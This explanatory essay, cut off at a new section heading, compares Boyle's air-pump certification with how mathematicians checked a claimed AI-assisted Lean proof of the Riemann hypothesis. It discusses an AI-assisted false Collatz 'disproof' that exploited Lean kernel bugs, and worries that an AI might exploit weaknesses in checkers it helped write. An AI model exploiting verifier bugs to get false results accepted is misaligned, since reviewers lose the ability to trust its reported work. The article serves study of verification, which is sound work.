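# How Scientific Communities Could Certify AI Discoveries That No Researcher Can Follow

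## How science came to accept results its readers had not seen

Certification is a scientific community's public judgement, made on stated grounds and with someone answerable for it, that people may rely on a result. Journal referees contribute to it, as do mathematicians who work through a colleague's proof and laboratories that repeat a rival's experiment. All of them assume that someone can follow how the result came about. AI systems now produce proofs, materials, protein structures and biological findings whose derivations no person can follow step by step. Several sciences now have to decide whether they can justifiably accept such results, and on what grounds.

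Part of the problem is old, since almost nobody who believes an experimental result has watched the experiment. In the 1660s the English natural philosopher Robert Boyle had to persuade readers of what had happened inside a glass vessel in Oxford or London, in a machine that hardly any of them would ever see. He relied on witnesses, very detailed reports and invitations to repeat the work. Modern journal articles still use recognisable versions of all three methods and share their weaknesses.

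### Boyle's air-pump

According to the historian Steven Shapin's *Pump and Circumstance* (1984), philosophers before about 1660 reserved the word "knowledge" for what they could prove, as in geometry, and called the rest opinion. The English experimenters gave up that standard for physics and held that explanations of nature were only ever probable. Their foundation was the "matter of fact", an experimental outcome so well attested that a reasonable person could be morally certain of it. They commonly compared nature to a clock, because a person can be sure of the hour on the dial without knowing how the wheels behind it work.

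For Boyle, an experimental result became a matter of fact only when many people had seen it and, in principle, anyone could. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on Boyle and his critics, sorts his ways of increasing the number of witnesses into three "technologies". The material technology was the air pump, the literary one was the way he wrote up what it did, and the social one was a set of conventions about who could testify and how experimenters should deal with each other.

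The instrument maker Ralph Greatorex and, above all, Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke built the pump in 1658 and 1659. A glass globe of about thirty quarts sat on top of a brass cylinder, with a stopcock between them. A rack and pinion moved a wooden piston, capped with shoe leather, up and down inside the cylinder. The operator began with the piston at the top and the stopcock closed. He wound the piston down and opened the stopcock, which let some of the globe's air into the cylinder. Then he shut the stopcock, pulled out a small valve and forced the piston up to drive that air out. Each round took more effort than the last. The machine also leaked, so Boyle sealed the top with a sticky plaster, poured salad oil around the piston and patched cracks in the glass with a paste of quicklime and cheese.

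Boyle wanted the pump mainly for one experiment. If you fill a tube with mercury and turn it upside down in a dish of mercury, a column about 29 inches high stays up, with an apparently empty space above it. Evangelista Torricelli had thought that the surrounding air holds the column up. Boyle reasoned that the column should sink if he removed the air, so he lowered the whole apparatus into the receiver and started pumping. After a quarter of an hour the mercury stood about an inch above the dish and would sink no further. Boyle attributed the last inch to leakage.

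Boyle also blamed the leak for a failed experiment. Two polished marble discs cling together in air, and he thought air pressure was the cause, so he expected them to separate in an emptied receiver. He hung a four-ounce weight on the lower disc to help it fall, but the discs stayed together. Boyle kept his hypothesis, and his own figures support blaming the leak. Air that can hold up an inch of mercury presses on a disc of that size with a force of about two pounds, and the lower disc and the added weight together came to less than half a pound.

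Most of Boyle's readers would never see the pump, so he tried to persuade them with reports detailed enough for them to picture the experiments. Shapin calls this virtual witnessing. Boyle said he would be "somewhat prolix", and his *New Experiments Physico-Mechanical* of 1660 describes 43 trials, including sizes, sealants and accidents. The engraving of the pump shows a particular machine, with shadows, and another of his plates shows a mouse lying dead in the receiver. He left "a conspicuous interval" between his results and his interpretations, so that readers could accept the results even if they doubted the interpretations. He also described trials that went wrong, which reassured beginners whose own attempts failed and gave readers some evidence that he was not hiding whatever hurt his case. Shapin cautions that no report can list every circumstance that might matter, and Boyle's reports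 were selective too.

Boyle also used witnesses to support his results. He repeated the mercury experiment before John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, whom he described as famous professors of mathematics, and he printed their names. Hooke drew up rules for the Royal Society, the London society of experimenters founded in 1660, under which some of those present signed the record. Boyle took the idea of relying on several witnesses from the criminal courts. He argued that one witness cannot convict a man of murder but two ordinarily can, because the most likely reason for separate testimonies to agree is that they are true. This argument depends on the witnesses being independent, and three friends of the host who stand together and expect the same outcome supply less than three independent testimonies. Boyle's readers also weighed witnesses by rank, and gave an Oxford professor's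 word more weight than an Oxfordshire peasant's.

### Hobbes and the locked room

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked this arrangement in August 1661, in his dialogue *Dialogus physicus*. As Shapin and Schaffer relate in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, he first disputed the experimenters' claim that their meetings were public. His fictional experimenter admits that the place is not public, that about fifty men meet there and that outsiders cannot simply walk in. Hobbes remarks that the master of the place could turn the fifty into a hundred if he liked. Open admission would not have satisfied him either. He argued that unless everybody watched the same display at the same moment, belief in it would rest on testimony, like belief in any other story about nature.

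Hobbes objected to Boyle's air pump on physical grounds. He thought part of the air was so fine that no seal could stop it. It would slip between the leather and the brass, or get in where the force on the piston stretched the cylinder. He concluded that the receiver was always full, and that a violent wind circulating inside it caused the effects Boyle attributed to removing air. His physics has since been abandoned, but the general point behind his objection still holds. An apparatus has theoretical assumptions built into it, and a critic who rejects those assumptions can reject the readings.

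Boyle answered Hobbes in print, but the experimenters never let him into their discussions. They did rebuild their pumps in the places he had criticised. Boyle's next machine at Oxford worked under water to keep the air out. In July 1662 the Society sent the London pump to a workman to make the piston and the top of the cylinder meet properly. Hobbes does not deserve all the credit, since the Society had been pressing Boyle for alterations some months before Hobbes's dialogue appeared. But he had been right about the leaks, and the experimenters had no procedure for hearing criticism from someone outside their circle of witnesses.

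### Few pumps, fewer copies

Replication means obtaining a result again, by the same method or an independent one. It was the best reply to Hobbes, because anyone with a pump could check a result without taking another person's word for it. But replication was rare, since pumps were expensive and Boyle could afford one only as the son of an earl. Shapin and Schaffer can trace only a handful of pumps in that decade, in London, Oxford, The Hague and Paris, with less certain reports of one in Cambridge and one in Halifax.

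Boyle's reports were about as detailed as reports can be, but they did not convey the skill needed to build his pump, and nobody built one from the text alone. The Dutch mathematician and astronomer Christiaan Huygens built one, but he had watched the London pump at work in the spring of 1661, and the builders of the Paris machine needed his help. The Accademia del Cimento, a society of experimenters in Florence, had the full printed description and built nothing. Otto von Guericke in Germany also had the description and built nothing from it, but he is a weak example because he already had a pump of his own design. Years later, Boyle conceded that he had heard "but of one or two engines" in working order.

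Much of that skill belonged to people whom the reports hardly mention. Boyle employed "laborants", "operators" and "chemical servants". The essay *modest witnesses*, drawing on Shapin, points out that they lacked the status to validate a result. According to a chapter on *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), when masters mentioned their technicians, it was usually to explain a mistake or an accident. Hooke, who rose to become the Society's curator of experiments, is the great exception, and his case shows how much the omission could matter. The London pump gave trouble all through 1662. It began to work better after Hooke took charge of it that November, and within six months he had it completely rebuilt. A reader who had only the printed account lacked the skill that Hooke supplied.

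### Huygens's column of water

Huygens had his pump working by the end of November 1661 and thought it better than Boyle's. A bladder stayed inflated in it all night, which Boyle had not managed. He stood a tube of water upside down in a vessel of water, put both into the pump's receiver and pumped. After five or six strokes the water in the tube fell to the level of the water outside, and he took this as proof that the receiver was empty. By the middle of December he claimed to remove 99 per cent of the air.

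Then he repeated the experiment with water that he had first left in the evacuated receiver for many hours, so that its dissolved air bubbled out. This water did not come down. When he let a small bubble into the tube, the water fell. Historians call the effect anomalous suspension. It was a serious problem for the view that only air pressure holds a column up, because on that view the column has to drop in an evacuated receiver.

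Huygens was sure that his receiver was empty, so he concluded that some unknown fluid besides ordinary air must be acting, and he began to treat the suspended water as the mark of a good pump. The English experimenters concluded that air remained in the receiver and that the water stayed suspended because the pump was bad. An English reply of 1662, printed in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IV. Correspondance 1662-1663*, grants that he argues very rationally but objects that everything depends on his supposition that the receiver is quite void of air.

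The sociologist Harry Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they judge whether the results are correct by whether a good instrument produced them. This circularity is harmless when the phenomenon is familiar, because everybody already knows what the instrument should show, but with a new phenomenon there is no known result to compare against.

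Boyle suggested that Huygens put a gauge inside the receiver, such as a small bladder or a bent tube of water with a trapped bubble, to find out how much air was left. Huygens answered that he had used bladders and had done the experiment more than thirty times. For a year and a half nobody in England could produce the effect, and the London pump was often too leaky for a fair trial. Huygens came to London in the summer of 1663. The first attempt failed, but the experiment worked within days. The Royal Society's archive holds a one-page record dated 8 July, *An experiment of Christian Huygens 'touching the Suspension of Water'*. Boyle now accepted that the water stayed up, but he still suspected leftover air because the experimenters had used no gauge.

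That autumn Boyle and Lord Brouncker, the Society's president, found that mercury carefully freed of air would stand 52 inches high in an ordinary room, without a pump, although the atmosphere supports only about 30. Boyle never published anything on the finding apart from one passing remark, although he had published the failure of the marbles, which he could explain. Shapin and Schaffer think he kept quiet because the finding threatened both his explanation of the air's behaviour and the standing of his pump. Huygens did publish on it, in the 1670s. In a letter now in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII. Correspondance 1670-1675*, he says that he first repeated the experiments to check what he had seen before.

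The physicist Michael Nauenberg has since run both versions of the experiment with a modern vacuum pump, in *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*. In ordinary water, the dissolved air bubbles out, collects at the top of the tube and pushes the column down while there is still plenty of air in the receiver. Without that push, a four-foot column of purged water falls only when the remaining air is too thin to support it, below about 0.15 of atmospheric pressure, and the early pumps evidently never reached that pressure. So the English were right about Huygens's pump. He had been convinced by seeing ordinary water drop after a few strokes, but bubbles were mostly responsible for the drop. Boyle had misread his own falling water in the same way. Leftover air cannot explain the mercury at 52 inches, however, because even the whole atmosphere could not hold it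 that high. A better candidate is attraction between the liquid and the glass, which Shapin and Schaffer list among the possible causes.

Shapin and Schaffer argue that the episode shows matters of fact rest on social conventions, which the experimenters had to negotiate. Other historians have disputed the larger story, including Schuster (2020), who in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'* contests Shapin's picture of Boyle's circle as the birthplace of an essentially new science. Shapin and Schaffer themselves, in *Up for Air* (2011), call their book a product of its times. The evidence from the pumps and letters does not depend on this dispute about origins, and it suggests that the regress is a severe practical difficulty but not an inescapable one. The difficulty eases when somebody finds a check that does not depend on the disputed result. Boyle's gauge was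 a reasonable attempt at such a check, though it relied on assumptions of its own, and Boyle and Hooke later calibrated their gauges differently.

### When nobody can follow the result

Boyle's readers had not seen the mercury fall, but Boyle and Wallis had, and a person could watch and understand every stage of the experiment. Computers removed that safeguard. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person cannot know them all, given the kind of creature a person is. What counts as relevant varies from person to person. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

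The distinction separates Boyle's readers from ours. The pump was opaque to a reader in Florence, but he could have travelled to London to inspect it. The work of a large collaboration is opaque to each member, but together the members can cover all the steps. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no group of people can reproduce or understand them in practice. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary trust in experts can extend to such calculations. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) objects that opacity is nothing new, since people long spoke of "sympathy" in nature where they could see the beginning and end of a process but nothing in between. That is true, but nobody designed those processes, whereas people build simulations and still cannot inspect all of what they built.

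*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* argues that the remedy for opacity depends on its cause. The essay cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of training, and by the way machine learning works at scale. Disclosure fixes the first, and teaching fixes the second. Four other causes can leave a willing and competent expert unable to follow results from computers and AI systems.

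A derivation may be too long for a person to check. In 1976 mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, and they needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. A mathematician could check any one of these by hand, but not all of them in a reasonable time. Since every step is of a familiar kind, a second program can check the proof.

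The reasons for a result may lie in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a network marks a chest X-ray as abnormal, the reasons are spread across millions of weights, and a radiologist could not learn them by reading those numbers. But people can test the network on new patients and count its errors.

A search may also be too large for anyone to watch. Suppose a team of software agents combs DNA databases overnight and reports one striking group of genes. Biologists can study those genes at the bench like any others, but they cannot review everything the agents looked at and rejected. They therefore have trouble judging whether the pattern is more than the most striking coincidence in a very large set of results.

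The hardest case is a result that uses concepts people lack. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and prints a mountain of tape. Someone without the idea of temperature could verify every line and never find the temperature. Some simulations already produce large-scale patterns that scientists have to invent a way to describe. Until they do, they can check that the computer made no mistakes but can't say what it found.

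Boyle's methods raise three questions about any such result: who witnessed what, what they reported, and what someone else has independently reproduced. A witness may have seen the derivation, only the output, or only another machine's approval of it, and it matters whether that person will take responsibility for the result if it fails. A report that leaves out the failed runs, the discarded candidates and the people who kept the system working is worth less than Boyle's, however long it is. In July 1663 a second pump in another country reproduced Huygens's result, but Huygens was there to help, and if Nauenberg is right, both pumps had left too much air in the glass.

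## The Riemann hypothesis: a machine-checked proof nobody has read in full

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture open since 1859. He works at Anthropic and had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

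The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified that the statement of the hypothesis and the proof were both correct, and said they had "full confidence" in the result, though nobody had read the whole proof.

### The hypothesis in plain words

The Riemann zeta function takes a number s and adds up 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on forever. At s = 2, the total is about 1.645. The sum settles on a value only for some s, but a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. You can picture the complex numbers as points on a plane, where a point's horizontal position is its real part.

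The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to explain. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

The positions of the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you are counting up to, which for one million is 1,000. A zero off the line would eventually cause much larger errors. According to a mathematics paper that lists Claude as its author, Bernhard Riemann thought the hypothesis very likely but did not pursue a proof because he did not need one for the eight-page memoir he was writing.

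Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The proof does not cover the much broader families of functions that people often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

### How a small program can check a very long proof

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so people use software.

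The claim that 2 + 2 = 4 is enough to show how such software works. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Two rules define addition. Rule A is n + 0 = n, and rule B is n + S(m) = S(n + m). The proof takes five lines:

1. 2 + 0 = 2, by rule A.
2. 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), by rule B.
3. 2 + 1 = S(2) = 3, from lines 1 and 2.
4. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), by rule B.
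5. 2 + 2 = S(3) = 4, from lines 3 and 4.

A program can check this proof one line at a time. For each line, it looks up the cited rule or earlier lines and compares the symbols. If line 3 were "2 + 1 = 4", the symbols would not match and the program would reject the proof. The program doesn't have to follow the overall argument, so a proof with a billion lines would take more time and memory to check but no more intelligence. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the lines or how they thought of them.

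Lean's rules are richer than these two, but the arrangement is similar. A mathematician or an AI system writes fairly compressed instructions, and a large part of Lean expands them into a complete proof. Nobody has to trust that part, because a much smaller program, called the proof checker or kernel, then checks whether each step of the proof is valid. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and concentrate on the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean.

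### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, and people disagreed about how much that code guaranteed. The joint statement on the Riemann hypothesis answers Buzzard's questions one by one.

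Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. He gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can still be well formed. People would have noticed this mistake, because nobody could have proved the statement. A mistake that made the theorem true but much easier to prove would be more dangerous.

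Sometimes the code doesn't attempt to prove the main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

Alpöge's case was easier, because the formal statement already existed and he had not written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had put the hypothesis into Mathlib, and a journal had accepted their paper 17 months before anyone had a proof. In words, their definition is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same convention that spoiled the Fermat example.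 It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

That short definition still relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll also used their library to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, which would have been hard if the basic definitions were wrong. Maier reports a further check, in which volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal result to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of any n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.78 × n × log log n. You can understand the inequality without knowing about the zeta function, so it's a good test of whether the formal statement of the hypothesis means what it should.

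The company Axiom, by contrast, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Checking this can be difficult for practical reasons. When Anthropic sent him its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

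MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) published a running log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Sutherland also found that the build's 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had tampered with the library. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof.

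The third question is whether the code proves what people think it proves. A Lean file can redefine familiar terms so that a theorem called "the Riemann hypothesis" states something trivial. It can also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning.

Comparator is the tool for this job. Someone who does not trust the proof writes a "challenge" file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement, including all the definitions it depends on, and that the proof uses no forbidden axioms. Lean's documentation for Comparator lists what a user still has to trust, including the kernel and the sandbox that isolates the untrusted code.

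Sutherland's log shows that the five headline theorems (the Riemann hypothesis and four versions for Dirichlet L-functions) depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat different representations as the same object, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. Most mathematicians use all three without noticing. A second tool, written separately from Comparator, also matched all five theorems to the challenge file.

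To learn what the code claims, a person needs to read only two short files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that one states the four Dirichlet versions and the other proves all five theorems by citing results from the remaining 175,185 modules.

### The checkers had bugs too

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Several such bugs turned up in 2026, so the question sounds less paranoid than it might have a few years ago.

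On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the error to Lean's proof-checking kernel. For one kind of type definition, the kernel dropped certain arguments before checking them, so a proof could contain a nonsensical expression. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean could also have accepted a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis or of its negation. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

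Worse, the disproof also got past nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another language, Rust. Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but older copies had an unrelated bug, fixed only the week before. The false proof contained exactly the kind of expression that those copies would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

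In September the security company Trail of Bits described another bug in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows Lean accepting a tiny bogus proof. The bug affected every stable version up to and including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's files. A successful compile was therefore weak evidence by itself. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs fixed this year could also get past Comparator unless the user ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

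The programmer Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, concluded that people needed a checker that had itself been proved correct. *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes his first attempt at one. At the end of July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified every step in set theory as it ran. The modified version handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He abandoned it but kept a useful by-product, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated type definitions from a few basic ones.

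This work produced a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that covers every run of the program in advance instead of one run at a time. In Lean, a proof of a statement is an object that belongs to that statement, and a contradiction is a statement to which nothing belongs. The proof about con-leche shows that whenever the checker accepts a body of mathematics, you can translate every statement into a set and every proof into a member of the set for the statement it proves. A contradiction becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

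This guarantee has limits, which de Moura sets out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). It depends on set theory being consistent, which nearly all mathematicians assume. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is partly circular. A correct program can still give a wrong result if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm.

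By 22:05 UTC on 20 November, Sutherland's log stood like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, on the full exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, on the full exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro, module by module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
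| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined: no support for one type definition in the proof |
| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the older core library |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, on the full exported proof | Still running |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

None of these programs found an invalid step. Those that declined had reached something they could not process.

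The joint statement, published at 13:55 the next day, differs slightly from the record. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, that kernel had not yet returned a result for the export on the morning of 22 November, and Buzzard was waiting for the full Comparator run. The communities may have meant the module-by-module check, which does use the official kernel and had finished on the first evening. This doesn't make me doubt the theorem, but a certificate should state exactly which checks have finished.

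Within days, the unfinished runs on the original, longer proof stopped mattering much, because a second proof appeared and a theorem needs only one valid proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he ran the full Comparator check on it. After five hours all six kernels had accepted it, including the two that were still running on the original in Sutherland's log above. Sutherland got the same result on two machines.

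### How independent were the checks?

Boyle's argument for using several witnesses depended on their being independent, but here Claude was involved in both the proof and the checks. Claude helped to find the proof and write the code. De Moura says that Claude also wrote con-leche and the proof of its correctness, under Breitner's heavy supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The shorter proof also came from Anthropic and Claude.

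Even if Claude had made a false proof, and con-leche had a weakness that Claude was likely to exploit because it wrote the checker, the proof would still have had to pass Lean's own kernel and nanoda. Different people wrote those two checkers in different programming languages. The Collatz affair shows that a false proof can pass both, but that took two separate bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught it. Lean4lean is less independent than its name suggests, because its treatment of type definitions is ported from the official kernel, and it had the same bug in July.

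Claude Code's part in running the checks is less worrying, since nobody has to trust its reports. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and digital fingerprints of the files. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes, and many people rebuilt the proof themselves. These replications use the same method, but strangers can do them from the written instructions alone, whereas Boyle's readers would have needed a pump and somebody who knew how to run it.

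Some people in the field still expect a false proof to get through eventually. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, somebody will post an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes Comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. Breitner is less worried about AI systems cheating unprompted, and had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. An undetected error in the Riemann proof is very unlikely, because its formal statement predates it, several unrelated kernels have checked the proof, and there is a second, much shorter proof. Maier quotes Sutherland telling *Scientific American* that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

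It is less clear who would answer for a mistake. Two communities put their names to the joint statement, and the organisations that support Lean and Mathlib endorsed it, but no individuals signed it. Mathematicians have started to build something more permanent, a public registry of results verified in Lean called *Palomar*, which Terence Tao (2026) announced in August. Tao, who serves on its scientific advisory board, thought it necessary because non-experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a repository proves what its owners claim.

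### From four colours to stacked oranges

Philosophers have worried about unread proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using a computer to check the cases. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey their proof, that is, read it from beginning to end and be convinced by it. Mathematicians believed the crucial step because a machine had reported success. Tymoczko concluded that they had brought something like an experiment into mathematics, and that accepting the theorem meant changing what they counted as a proof.

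Tymoczko made the point with a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon first gives ordinary proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason for believing a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer was much the same.

Referees were in that position with the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with extensive computation. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but could not certify all of it, and the journal still published it.

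Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. AI has since made such work far faster. By Hales's account, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

Formal proofs answer part of Tymoczko's objection. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for one theorem. A kernel is a general tool that people test on thousands of theorems and can replace with a rival. Nobody accepted the Riemann hypothesis because "Claude says" it is true. People can survey the formal statement, and specialists can survey a kernel. But Tymoczko was right that belief in the theorem now rests partly on facts about machines, such as whether the processors and compilers worked correctly.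 Running different kernels on different computers makes a shared failure improbable, but a person still can't survey the proof.

Human readers can also miss problems in a proof, and one such case came to light on the day of Alpöge's release. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

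### What people understand so far

Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists three results that appeared together on 20 November, ordered by how far people have "digested" them. Alpöge contributed to all three, and each has a Lean proof.

The first proof in Tao's ranking shows that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it up in a form people can read, with heavy AI assistance. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. A reader can make out its general strategy, but the text still needs work before it is a properly written proof. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean, though this at least meant there was no written proof that could fail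 to match the formal one. Tao expected people to need some time to digest it, but thought it would help that they could ask a human author.

The proof's general route is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three stages. The first sets an upper limit, only slightly above the square root of x, on certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. This limit holds for every x within certain intervals, which occur arbitrarily far along the number line. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums behave in a way the limit rules out, so no such zeros exist. The third rules out zeros to the left as well, because the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line.

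Specialists know the last two stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. According to Maier's summary, Alpöge's note traces the idea to Stepanov, who proved an analogous hypothesis for certain curves by using polynomials that vanish to a high degree at chosen points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a very long chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another.

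Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8 per cent, and their reduced version never compiled.

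Sernau's group got much further by rewriting the proof. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the 76,000-line version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. The group also released a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide for human readers. Jay scales down Alpöge's 250,000 pages to estimate that the compact version would correspond to a little under 1,300 pages of prose. The estimate is very rough, but a determined specialist could read a proof of that length.

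Rubinstein has begun to write an account of the proof in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. In his 265-page draft of 22 November, he deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about primes. He reduces that inequality to thirteen separate hypotheses, none of which he proves outright in the draft, and lists what he takes from the Lean code. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and a series of talks. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a full exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a proof.

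## Quantum Yang–Mills theory: is the theorem the one announced?

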